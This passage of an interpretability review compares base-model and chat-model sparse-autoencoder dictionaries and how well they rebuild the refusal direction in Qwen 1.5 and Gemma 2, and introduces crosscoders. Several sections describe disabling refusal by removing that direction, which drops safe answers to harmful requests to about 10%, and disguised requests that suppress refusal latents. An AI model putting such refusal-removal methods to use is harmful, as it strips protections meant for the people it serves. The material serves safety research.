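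(190 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.60) / 200 = (38 + 6) / 200 = 0.22

Someone who saw only the 0.22 would probably conclude that the dictionary works about as well on conversations as on web text. But even if it explained none of the variance at the template tokens, the average unexplained variance would rise only to 0.24. Template tokens affect the average even less when replies are longer. With 1,000 tokens and the same ten template tokens, the original figures average 0.204.

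If activations vary more at template tokens than elsewhere, those tokens count for more in the average. This may be why Qwen's special-token errors show up in Li and colleagues' overall figures.

### Do base dictionaries fail here?

The studies of base dictionaries described so far don't report a separate error for template tokens, though such a measurement may exist elsewhere. That base dictionaries reconstruct these tokens badly is therefore a natural inference, not a measured result. Li and colleagues do report special tokens separately, but they trained every SAE on the chat model's own activations. Their results show what happens when the training text lacks a template, but not how much worse a dictionary gets when its activations also come from a base model.

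Web text contains no turn markers for a dictionary to learn from. Dictionaries trained on a chat model with such text have large errors at special tokens, at least in Qwen. The patching experiment suggests that base and chat activations differ at these tokens in ways that affect the reply. A dictionary trained on a base model with web text learns from neither chat-formatted text nor chat-model activations, so there is little reason to expect it to do better than the Pile dictionaries of Li and colleagues.

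A base dictionary could still reconstruct part of the activation at the template tokens, even though it was never trained on a turn marker. This is because a chat model may summarise a request at these tokens using directions that the base model already uses elsewhere, such as a direction for violence or for medical advice. The feature-drift hypothesis would predict this.

A large error could also be fairly harmless. Suppose post-training adds the same vector to the activation at the newline after "model" in every conversation, and a base dictionary misses it. The squared error would be large, but the missing vector would contain no information about the request, so the latents could still show whether the user had asked for a recipe or a poison.

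To check this, researchers could splice a base dictionary into a chat model and report the error at each of the five tokens between message and reply. They would first need to subtract each position's average activation and average reconstruction, which would remove any constant offset and leave only errors that vary with the conversation. The test could use existing conversations, and a comparison with a dictionary trained on the same base model using chat data would show how much of the error comes from the text.

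Even a good score on that test wouldn't show that a dictionary captures refusal, because requests differ in many other ways, including topic, length and language. For a more specific test, researchers can check whether the dictionary's latents can rebuild the refusal direction at the last template token, where Galichin and colleagues measure it.

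## Refusal in Qwen 1.5: the effect of the dictionary's training text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (November 2024), Kissane and colleagues used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat to test whether a dictionary's training text affects how many latents it needs to represent the refusal direction. One of the team had noticed that a Gemma 2 2B dictionary trained on pre-training text needed a great many.

### Same model, different text

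The team trained two SAEs on the chat model's residual stream at layer 13 of 24. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One was trained on text from the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of people's conversations with various chat models.

Both training texts were in Qwen's chat template. Each Pile passage replaced the user's message and was followed by the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The webtext dictionary was therefore trained on many turn markers, unlike the Pile dictionaries of Li and colleagues, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain its mistakes. But the text before those markers was seldom a request, let alone a harmful one.

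| Test text | Dictionary | Active latents (L0) | Loss added | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | chat-data | 57 | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| Conversations | webtext | 75 | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| The Pile | chat-data | 71 | 0.62 | 74.2% |
| The Pile | webtext | 63 | 0.28 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary explains about six percentage points more variance than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the webtext dictionary recovers 95.1% of the loss, compared with 96.2% for the chat-data dictionary. These scores come from only 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens, but someone relying on them could reasonably decide that the webtext dictionary is good enough.

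### Rebuilding the refusal direction

For the refusal test, the team took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and computed the refusal direction r from the chat model's activations at the last token. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and computed the difference again from the reconstructions:

r_rec = mean(x̂ on harmful requests) − mean(x̂ on harmless requests)

If a dictionary preserves what separates the two sets, r_rec points the same way as r. The chat-data dictionary's r_rec had a much higher cosine similarity with r than the webtext dictionary's. It also had a lower relative error, ‖r − r_rec‖² / ‖r‖², which measures errors in length as well as direction. Another SAE, trained on just 100 million tokens of LMSYS instructions without the replies, also outperformed the webtext dictionary, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on more training text or on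 text that includes written refusals.

To count how many latents r_rec depends on, the team used the fact that the SAE's offset b cancels in the subtraction:

r_rec = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and mᵢ is its mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones. They ranked the latents by the size of mᵢ, kept the top k, and chose new weights for those k directions to bring the sum as close to r as possible.

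With the best weight, a single latent reconstructs the refusal direction r with a relative error of 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and r. In the toy model, the rejection-letter latent has c = 0.8, so it leaves 36% of the refusal direction unexplained. Adding the "no way" latent brings the error to zero. In Qwen, one latent from the chat-data dictionary had a lower error than 32 latents from the webtext dictionary.

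The ranking picks the latents whose activations differ most between the two sets, which may not be the best combination for reconstructing r. With a more thorough search, fewer webtext latents might be enough. But the ranking method was the same for both dictionaries, so it doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

The six-point difference in explained variance barely indicated this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for how well SAEs do the tasks people want them for.

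### What the top latents respond to

To interpret the latents, the team looked at the passages that activated each one most strongly in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS conversations. They describe these investigations as shallow. The table gives the three latents with the largest differences in each dictionary.

| Dictionary | mᵢ | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-data | 1.55 | template tokens after a harmful request, before a refusal |
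| Chat-data | 0.92 | the same, often with sexual content |
| Chat-data | −0.79 | template tokens after a harmless request |
| Webtext | 1.18 | template tokens, often after an assistant's reply |
| Webtext | 0.99 | newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Webtext | −0.84 | template tokens after a harmless request |

A reader could nearly work out the definition of r from the chat-data latents. From the webtext latents with positive differences, the reader would learn only that a turn has ended and that the subject may be chemistry. The webtext dictionary does have a latent for the end of a harmless request, and its failure to fire could be a hint, but noticing that a latent is inactive is much harder than reading one that fires.

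The team also looked for the latent in each dictionary whose direction is closest to r. In the chat-data dictionary, this is the top latent in the table, and it is much closer to r than any webtext latent. The webtext dictionary's closest latent often fires on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the team thinks it represents references to harm in general. Such a latent would probably also fire on a history question about a bombing, which a chat model should answer. Steering with the chat-data latent also affected refusals more than steering with the webtext latent did.

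### Changing the model instead of the text

All of these dictionaries were trained on the chat model's activations. The team then trained two more on the activations of the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same two texts, formatting and settings. They tested these two against the chat model's refusal direction.

The base model's dictionary trained on conversations produced an r_rec closer to r than the chat model's dictionary trained on the Pile did, and its best single latent was also closer. For refusal in Qwen 1.5, the dictionary's training text mattered more than whether it was trained on the base or chat model.

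The activations of Qwen's base model already contain a direction close to r, and an SAE learns it if the SAE's training text includes enough requests. The lack of a refusal latent in a base dictionary trained on webtext therefore doesn't mean that post-training created the behaviour. Some of the gaps in base dictionaries come from their training text, and training a new dictionary on the chat model with the same web pages wouldn't fill them.

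The remedy works only if the base model already has the refusal direction. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (September 2024), Kissane and colleagues tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusals in the base model, so post-training seems mostly to have strengthened something the base model already had.

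The remaining model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Its pre-training data predates ChatGPT's release, so it can't have included ChatGPT's refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt replies, while the chat version gave long moral explanations. The refusal directions also transferred less well between the two versions. The team took this as evidence that fine-tuning had added new or different representations of refusal. If so, chat text alone might not be enough to fix a base dictionary for such a model, but the dictionary experiment didn't include LLaMA.

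The base version of Qwen 1.5 may also have seen chat data in pre-training. It handled Qwen's chat template well, whereas the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's. Readers pointed out in the discussion under the post that the developers of Qwen2, its successor, had included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models in pre-training. Kissane and colleagues then listed the lack of information about Qwen 1.5's data as a limitation. If its pre-training was similar, the base model had already learned part of what post-training usually teaches, and the experiment understates how much the choice of model would matter elsewhere. However, leaked chat data probably doesn't fully explain refusals in base models. According to the same discussion, Pythia 12B, which was trained only on the Pile, refused 13% of the harmful requests.

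### Why rare concepts go missing

Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference between their dictionaries to how often a concept appears in the training text. Text about harm is common in the Pile, but instructions to do harm are rare, and an SAE with about 32,000 latents has too few to devote one to a rare concept. They cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that a concept's frequency in the training data is closely tied to whether a dictionary represents it, and that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

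A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent. A refusal latent would remove 5.76 of squared error wherever a refusal is coming, as in the toy model, and a latent for recipe quantities would remove 1 wherever it fires. Recipe quantities make up one token in 10,000 in both texts. Tokens just before a refusal make up one in 5,000 in the chat data and one in a million in the web text. The average saving per token is then:

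| Latent | Chat data | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5.76 / 5,000 = 0.00115 | 5.76 / 1,000,000 = 0.000006 |
| Recipe quantities | 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 | 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 |

The refusal latent is worth more than 11 times as much as the recipe latent on chat data, but on web text the recipe latent is worth about 17 times as much as the refusal latent, even though the refusal direction is much larger each time it appears.

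Experiments in other domains fit this account. In *Domain Specific SAEs*, Jacob Drori had people rate how closely latents related to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Latents from an SAE specialised in mathematics tended to score higher. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds that, in SAEs for image models, how well latents match a concept depends partly on how common the concept is. For one rare label, birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed the attribute.

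If the explanation is right, a wide enough dictionary trained on web text should also contain a refusal latent. Kissane and colleagues proposed testing this with Gemma Scope's base dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents, but left it for later work.

### Evidence from larger models

The Qwen experiment covers one small model, with one SAE trained for each combination of model and text. SAE training is partly random, so a repeat could give somewhat different latents, and the team didn't measure how different. They used an older type of SAE, which keeps its latents sparse by penalising the total size of their activations instead of using TopK or JumpReLU.

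Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They explain that Gemma Scope's original chat-model dictionaries were trained on pre-training text formatted as user prompts, the same combination of chat model and pre-training text as in Kissane and colleagues' webtext dictionary. After further training on conversations, the best single latent detected harmful requests much better.

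It still closed only about half the gap with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Chat text therefore helps in a larger model too, but no single latent in the dictionary captures all the relevant information in the activations.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations. After the extra training on chat data, the gap was 0.039. The original reconstructions had kept most of the information about harmful intent, and the extra training recovered little more. The gain was larger for single latents, which suggests that the chat data mainly concentrated information that had been spread across many latents.

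Two of their variations cast some doubt on the rare-concept explanation. In one, they reset a share of the latents before the extra training, in case every latent was already in use. In the other, they made the concept more frequent by adding the harmful prompts from the probe's training set to the SAE's training text. Neither made a clear difference, though at least one should have helped if the only obstacles were a lack of free latents and the concept's rarity. However, the conversations may already have contained enough harmful requests, and Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may be too noisy to show small effects.

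*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a more favourable result for webtext dictionaries. The researchers used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the same chat model and rebuilt refusal directions from only the latents that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. For eleven categories of refusal, the average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original directions ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. This is evidence against the idea that a dictionary needs chat text to represent refusal compactly.

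The Gemma and Qwen experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differ. Gemma 2 9B is about 18 times larger than the Qwen model, and its SAEs use JumpReLU and were trained on at least ten times as many tokens. The Gemma researchers also chose latents by how often they fired on refused prompts, not by the difference in mean activation, and scored each prompt separately. Running the Qwen test unchanged on the Gemma dictionaries would show whether webtext dictionaries improve with scale or whether the Gemma test is easier.

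### One refusal direction or several

Every refusal score in the Qwen study depends on r, and so assumes that a single direction adequately represents refusal. Researchers now disagree about that assumption, and *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the challenges to it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, measured at the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, measured at the tokens after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a manipulative prompt had stopped it from refusing.

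The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters most for the Qwen result. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages for the two sets mixes the two properties. Kissane and colleagues label their best chat-data latent "refusal" or "end of harmful request", which doesn't settle which property it represents. Their webtext latent for references to harm might be a reasonable match for a harmfulness direction measured earlier in the prompt, but the test would not show this.

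Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for different categories of refusal typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs are nearly at right angles. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found greater similarity between the two types they compared. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The part they share there makes up 85–90% of each direction's squared length.

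The closer matching may explain part of the difference, because prompts that share a topic and wording leave fewer irrelevant differences in the averages. Son and colleagues found the strongest agreement in early to middle layers and the clearest specialisation in later ones. Kissane and colleagues used layer 13 of 24, just past the middle, where a single direction is probably a better approximation than near the output.

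The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, but the direction for Bashkir is almost at a right angle to it at the layer used for English. The Bashkir refusal signal peaks several layers later. A dictionary could therefore score well on the English refusal direction at one layer and still be of little use to an auditor studying refusals in Bashkir.

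Even for one kind of refusal in one language, r depends on how researchers compute it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusals with wrong answers and finds that the difference in means and a trained probe give different directions. The difference in means has 96% of its length in the plane spanned by the two directions along which activations vary most, while the probe's direction has 47% there. Because SAE training favours directions with high variance, a dictionary might rebuild the difference in means well and still lose some of what separates individual refusals from other answers.

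None of this reverses the ranking of the Qwen dictionaries, since the team tested them all against the same r, but it's still unclear which part of refusal the webtext dictionaries miss. Scoring each dictionary separately on a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's message and on a refusal direction just before the reply could show which. If the rare-concept explanation is right, a webtext dictionary should do noticeably better on harmfulness than on refusal, because web pages often describe harm but rarely contain an assistant about to turn down a request.

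## Refusal in Gemma 2: old latents that fire on new inputs

The Qwen results show that a base model can already contain the direction a chat model uses to refuse. Galichin and colleagues propose more broadly that post-training mostly keeps the base model's directions and changes when each one is active. They tested this feature-drift hypothesis with reconstruction scores for six models and a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

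### Reconstruction in six models

The six models are Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. For each, the team trained base dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Every dictionary has 65,536 latents, 100 of which fire on each token. The team trained each dictionary on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public pre-training corpus.

Switching from web text to conversations, while still using the base model, raised unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3 points. About two-thirds of the increase came from the change in text. This fits the finding that training text mattered more than the choice of model for refusal in Qwen 1.5.

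The team also trained dictionaries on the chat models' activations from conversations. These explained about 9 percentage points more variance than the base dictionaries did on the same chat activations. They were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so longer training might well widen the gap.

Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with almost no loss from either switch. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in the pre-training of Qwen's base models, which makes the base and chat versions more alike. That explains why changing the model made little difference, but it doesn't explain as clearly why changing the text also made little difference, since Qwen's dictionaries were trained on the same web text as the others. The Qwen 2.5 results are a poor guide to models whose pre-training contained few conversations.

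### Two ratios for measuring drift

Kissane and colleagues had explained transfer by the similarity of base and chat activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

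explained ratio = mean ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / mean ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in at least one)

Here x̂_chat is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. An explained ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. A low intersection ratio means the same token activates mostly different latents in the two models.

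In the toy model, suppose the poison request gives the activation (0.6, 3, 2.4) in the chat model, as before, and (0, 3, 0) in the base model. The cosine similarity is 0.77, so the token qualifies, and the squared distance is 6.12. The dictionary with the rejection-letter latent, limited to two active latents, reconstructs the chat activation with a squared error of 1, so the explained ratio is 1/6.12, or 0.16. The chemistry latent fires in both models and the rejection-letter latent fires only in the chat model, so the intersection ratio is 1/2.

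The other toy dictionary, which has only "formal" and "chemistry", also has an intersection ratio of 1/2, because "formal" fires only in the chat model. But it misses the refusal completely, and its explained ratio is 5.76/6.12, or 0.94. So a dictionary can miss the change that matters even when there is a change in which latents fire.

Across the six models and three depths, the explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 active latents, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

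The explained ratio is the better evidence of the two. It shows that base dictionaries capture at least part of what post-training changed, though perhaps not much. For a token with a ratio of 0.7, the reconstruction might cover as little as 16% of the distance from the base activation to the chat activation (1 − √0.7). For a ratio of 0.3, the minimum is 45%. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the error is presumably unrelated to post-training.

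The intersection ratio is harder to interpret. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low value could also mean the dictionary represents the chat model poorly. They rule this out because reconstruction got only 7–9 points worse overall. But that figure is an average over all tokens, and reconstruction may be worse on the tokens where the two models differ most, which are the only ones the ratio covers.

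Latents can also change a lot when activations barely move. Chopra (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared the model before and after, using a dictionary trained on the original chat model. After fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.980 with the originals, but the similarity between the latent activations was only 0.707. For a task about logical relations between sentences, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

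Chopra takes this as evidence of a large hidden change in meaning. Part of the drop could come from the dictionary itself, because a tiny decrease switches off a latent that was just above its firing threshold. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The tokens that Galichin and colleagues selected differ far more between models, so their intersection ratio would probably be low even if post-training had not systematically reassigned latents.

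Chopra also concludes that refusal training changes early layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do, because 30 latents flipped on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. However, the method lists the ten most affected latents for each direction of change it flags, so the counts show only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

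To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues used layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the refusal direction r from the chat model's activations at the last template token. They then ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. For each ranking, they found the nonnegative weighted sum of the top k latents' directions that was closest to r.

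| Latents used (k) | Cosine with r, chosen from chat model | Error | Cosine with r, chosen from base model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.12 | 0.987 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.811 | 0.31 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 | 0.34 | 0.882 |

The error is the relative error from the Qwen experiment, and the rule that it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity with r, also holds for several latents. With the best weights, the missing part is at a right angle to the rebuilt direction r_k, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

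‖r‖² = ‖r_k‖² + ‖r − r_k‖²

The length of r_k is c times the length of r. Dividing by ‖r‖² gives 1 = c² + error. For c = 0.51, the error is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, which agrees with the reported 0.738. A cosine of 0.51 therefore leaves about three-quarters of the squared length of r unrecovered. The latents chosen from the base model recover 12% of the squared length, less than half as much as those chosen from the chat model.

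Both results are better than chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so 64 random directions would recover about 3% (64/2,304) of the squared length, even with negative weights allowed.

Only 5 of the 64 latents appear in both sets. If the sets were unrelated, they would share about 0.06 latents on average (64 × 64 / 65,536), so the overlap is greater than chance would produce. Still, most of the latents that best separate harmful from harmless requests in the chat model are not among the best in the base model. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as drift, meaning that post-training has made existing latents fire on harmful requests.

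The overlap doesn't quite establish that. The hypothesis predicts that the chat model's refusal latents stay mostly inactive when the base model is given the same requests, but the paper reports only which latents ranked in the top 64, so a latent that ranked 65th in the base model would count as new.

The prompts also differed in format. The chat model received each request in its template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a newline. Some latents may have changed rank because of the format rather than post-training. Running the chat model on the plain format too would help separate the two effects.

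Galichin and colleagues also say that base models lack the ability to refuse harmful requests, but the base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused about half of them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that harmful prompts already activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models. These findings support the idea that post-training reuses old directions, but suggest that it may often strengthen an existing response instead of making latents fire on new inputs.

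### Removing and adding the rebuilt direction

The rebuilt direction affects behaviour more than one would expect from its cosine. When Galichin and colleagues removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing r itself had the same effect. When they removed the direction rebuilt from the base model's latents, about 70% of answers were still safe.

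Adding a direction gave weaker results. The direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while the one rebuilt from the base model's latents made it refuse fewer than 5%.

The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so r may also contain differences in topic and wording. This could be one reason removal works so well with three-quarters of r missing. If the latents capture mainly the part of r that controls refusal, 0.51 is too low a measure of how good they are.

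But many directions near r can trigger a refusal, so a similar effect on behaviour doesn't show that two directions are the same. The eleven refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are typically about as similar to one another as the rebuilt direction is to r, yet adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

Addition may have given the weaker result because the added vector was too short. The rebuilt direction is only 0.51 times as long as r, and its component along r is 0.51², or 0.26, times the length of r. If Galichin and colleagues added it at that length, as their formula suggests, they added only about a quarter of the usual amount along r. The study of eleven refusal directions avoided this problem by choosing a strength for each model that reliably produced refusals. Removing a direction doesn't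 depend on its length, which could explain why the two tests disagree.

### How much is missing from the dictionary

The dictionary may still be able to represent the missing three-quarters of r. Raising k from 32 to 64 latents increased the recovered share of r's squared length from 19% to 26%, so a larger k would presumably have recovered more. The method also ignores latents that fire more on harmless requests, such as one of the top three in Qwen 1.5.

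In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured how well a whole dictionary reconstructs the refusal direction in the same chat model. They used Gemma Scope's base dictionaries, then trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations.

| What rebuilds the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B | Cosine | Share of squared length missing |
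|---|---|---|
| 64 latents chosen from the base model | 0.34 | 88% |
| 64 latents chosen from the chat model | 0.51 | 74% |
| Whole Gemma Scope base dictionary | 0.86 | 26% |
| The same dictionary after training on conversations | 0.98 | 4% |

The last two shares follow from the cosines, assuming the best possible scaling. The increase in cosine from 0.86 to 0.98 removes about 85% of the remaining error, though Yeo and colleagues describe it as slight.

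The two studies used different SAEs and prompts, but a rough comparison suggests that about half of the refusal direction's squared length is present in the base dictionary but scattered outside the top 64 latents, and about another quarter is absent. Training the dictionary further on conversations recovers most of the absent quarter. That training introduced a new model and new text at once, and the text alone may explain the gain, as in Qwen 1.5, so the recovery doesn't show that post-training created the missing part.

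Galichin and colleagues had already trained chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, but they don't report using one to rebuild the refusal direction r. If 64 latents from a chat dictionary also reached only 0.51, the low score would be due to the method. If they came much closer to r, the base dictionary would be missing something.

The extra training also improved how well the dictionary handled the model's own replies to harmless instructions. At layer 15, splicing in the original base dictionary raised the loss from 0.299 to 0.445, while the adapted one raised it only to 0.321. Yeo and colleagues did not consider this important for their purposes because they selected latents from the prompts, not the replies. The difference could matter to an auditor who wants to follow a refusal as the model writes it.

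### Harm latents upstream of refusal

Two studies from 2025 used SAEs to trace refusal back to latents for particular kinds of harm. Both applied base-model dictionaries to chat models. Yeo and colleagues say their dictionaries, from Gemma Scope and the similar Llama Scope, were trained on base-model activations. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, studied Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, which had no chat dictionaries for that model size.

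Yeo and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that point roughly along the refusal direction and affect how the reply begins. They searched separately for each of seven categories of harm, including fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and these had the most influence on whether the model refused. The team calls them refusal latents and treats the remaining, category-specific ones as harm latents.

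Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activation of the refusal latents at the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%, even though the random set was 100 times larger. This supports the view that the model first detects a kind of harm and then activates a more general refusal signal at the end of the prompt. However, the team selected the harm latents partly because they point along the refusal direction, so suppressing them may weaken the refusal signal directly as well as through the detection of harm.

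Separating harm latents from refusal latents also helps explain why some disguised harmful requests succeed. Yeo and colleagues compared blunt requests that Llama refused with disguised versions that it answered. On the disguised versions, the refusal latents were 40% less active but the harm latents only 10% less, so Llama apparently still detected most of the harm. In Gemma, the refusal latents were 73% less active and the harm latents 49% less, so the disguise seems to have affected harm detection as well.

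The refusal latents' labels are less helpful. One of Llama's is automatically labeled as being about advertising and promotional content, and others as being about the safe use of products. Yeo and colleagues think that several of them represent caution or the need for approval, which would make sense in both product warnings and refusals. Searching the labels for "refusal" would not have turned up these latents. The team also admits that some of the selected latents are not obviously related to harm or refusal, and suggests that dictionaries trained on chat models might do better.

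For each latent at layer 5, Lee and colleagues calculated how much a small push along its direction would increase the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15. They did this for three harmless requests that Gemma 2 2B normally answers.

For a request about hugging someone, the top latents included ones for sexual content and sexual violence. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, they included one for infectious disease, and for a question about getting a client to pay, one for fraud. Adding one of these latents to the prompt's activations made the model refuse, usually for a matching reason. With the fraud latent, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people. Latents for greetings, farewells and friendly gestures were at the bottom of the ranking for the hugging request.

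Most of these labels came from pre-training text and still described the latents' effects in the chat model, but a latent labelled as protests and law enforcement fired mostly on words about death. The evidence is thin, because the team wrote all three prompts to be close to the border of refusal and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The model also answered all three requests without intervention, so the experiment shows what intervening on these latents can do, but not that they cause refusals in ordinary use.

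Neither study repeated its interventions in the base model, so neither can show that the latents fire on new inputs. The infectious-disease latent may instead fire on the same text as before, while post-training has changed later layers so that they now turn it into a refusal. Galichin and colleagues did not test this possibility. Adding the same latent in both models and comparing the results could detect such a change, but comparing how latents fire at layer 5 would not.

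### Whether refusal needs anything new

Much of Gemma's refusal behavior depends on directions already present in the base model. Latents from base dictionaries fire on harmful requests in the chat model, and changing them changes whether it refuses. This supports Galichin and colleagues' practical advice to monitor how existing latents shift after fine-tuning as well as to search for new ones.

Their stronger claim, that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts "rather than learning new ones", doesn't follow. A base dictionary can describe a chat model only in terms of directions learned from the base model, so every latent it finds will be an old one. Anything new would be in the reconstruction error, and a noticeable part of Gemma's refusal direction is there. Galichin and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, calling drift a more complete but not exhaustive account. Testing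 for new directions requires a dictionary that can include them. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat models together and found latents specific to the chat model.

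## Chat-specific latents found by training on both models at once

A crosscoder is trained on the base and chat models together, so it can include directions that only one of them uses. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a research note they describe as preliminary. Minder and colleagues then tested it on Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the latents that looked new to the chat model were also in the base model. Using a different sparsity rule largely fixed the problem.

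### One firing rule and two directions

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer, x_base and x_chat, and computes one firing strength for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · x_base + e_j,chat · x_chat + b_j)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The detector e has a part for each model, but there is only one f_j. The latent also has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses the same f_j with both:

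x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Training reduces the reconstruction error in both models. If a latent helps only with the chat model's activations, a base direction of any length would just add error, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative lengths of the two directions should therefore show which model uses the latent. Lindsey and colleagues' measure of this, in the form that Minder and colleagues give, is:

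Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. It counts as base-only if Δ is 0.1 or less, and as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

A base dictionary can't learn a direction that base activations never contain, so the chat-only latents are candidates for what it lacks. Finding them doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance, unlike the refusal tests, which needed sets of harmful and harmless requests. But the candidates are only useful if the base model doesn't use latents whose base direction has length zero.

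### Two ways to get a false entry

The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which training adds to the squared reconstruction errors:

penalty = λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model uses it as well.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. In the toy model, suppose the poison request produces a refusal component of 2.4 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model. The base model uses the same direction at a quarter of the strength, so Δ should be 0.875 and the latent shouldn't count as chat-only. Let λ be 1.6. Reconstructing the base model's 0.6 would remove 0.36 of squared error but add 0.96 to the penalty. Reconstructing only part of it would also add more to the penalty than it removes in error, so the loss is lowest when the base direction has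 length zero. In the chat model, reconstructing 1.6 of the 2.4 removes 5.12 of squared error for a penalty of 2.56, so the chat direction keeps a nonzero length. Δ is then 1, and the base model's weaker refusal signal becomes part of the reconstruction error.

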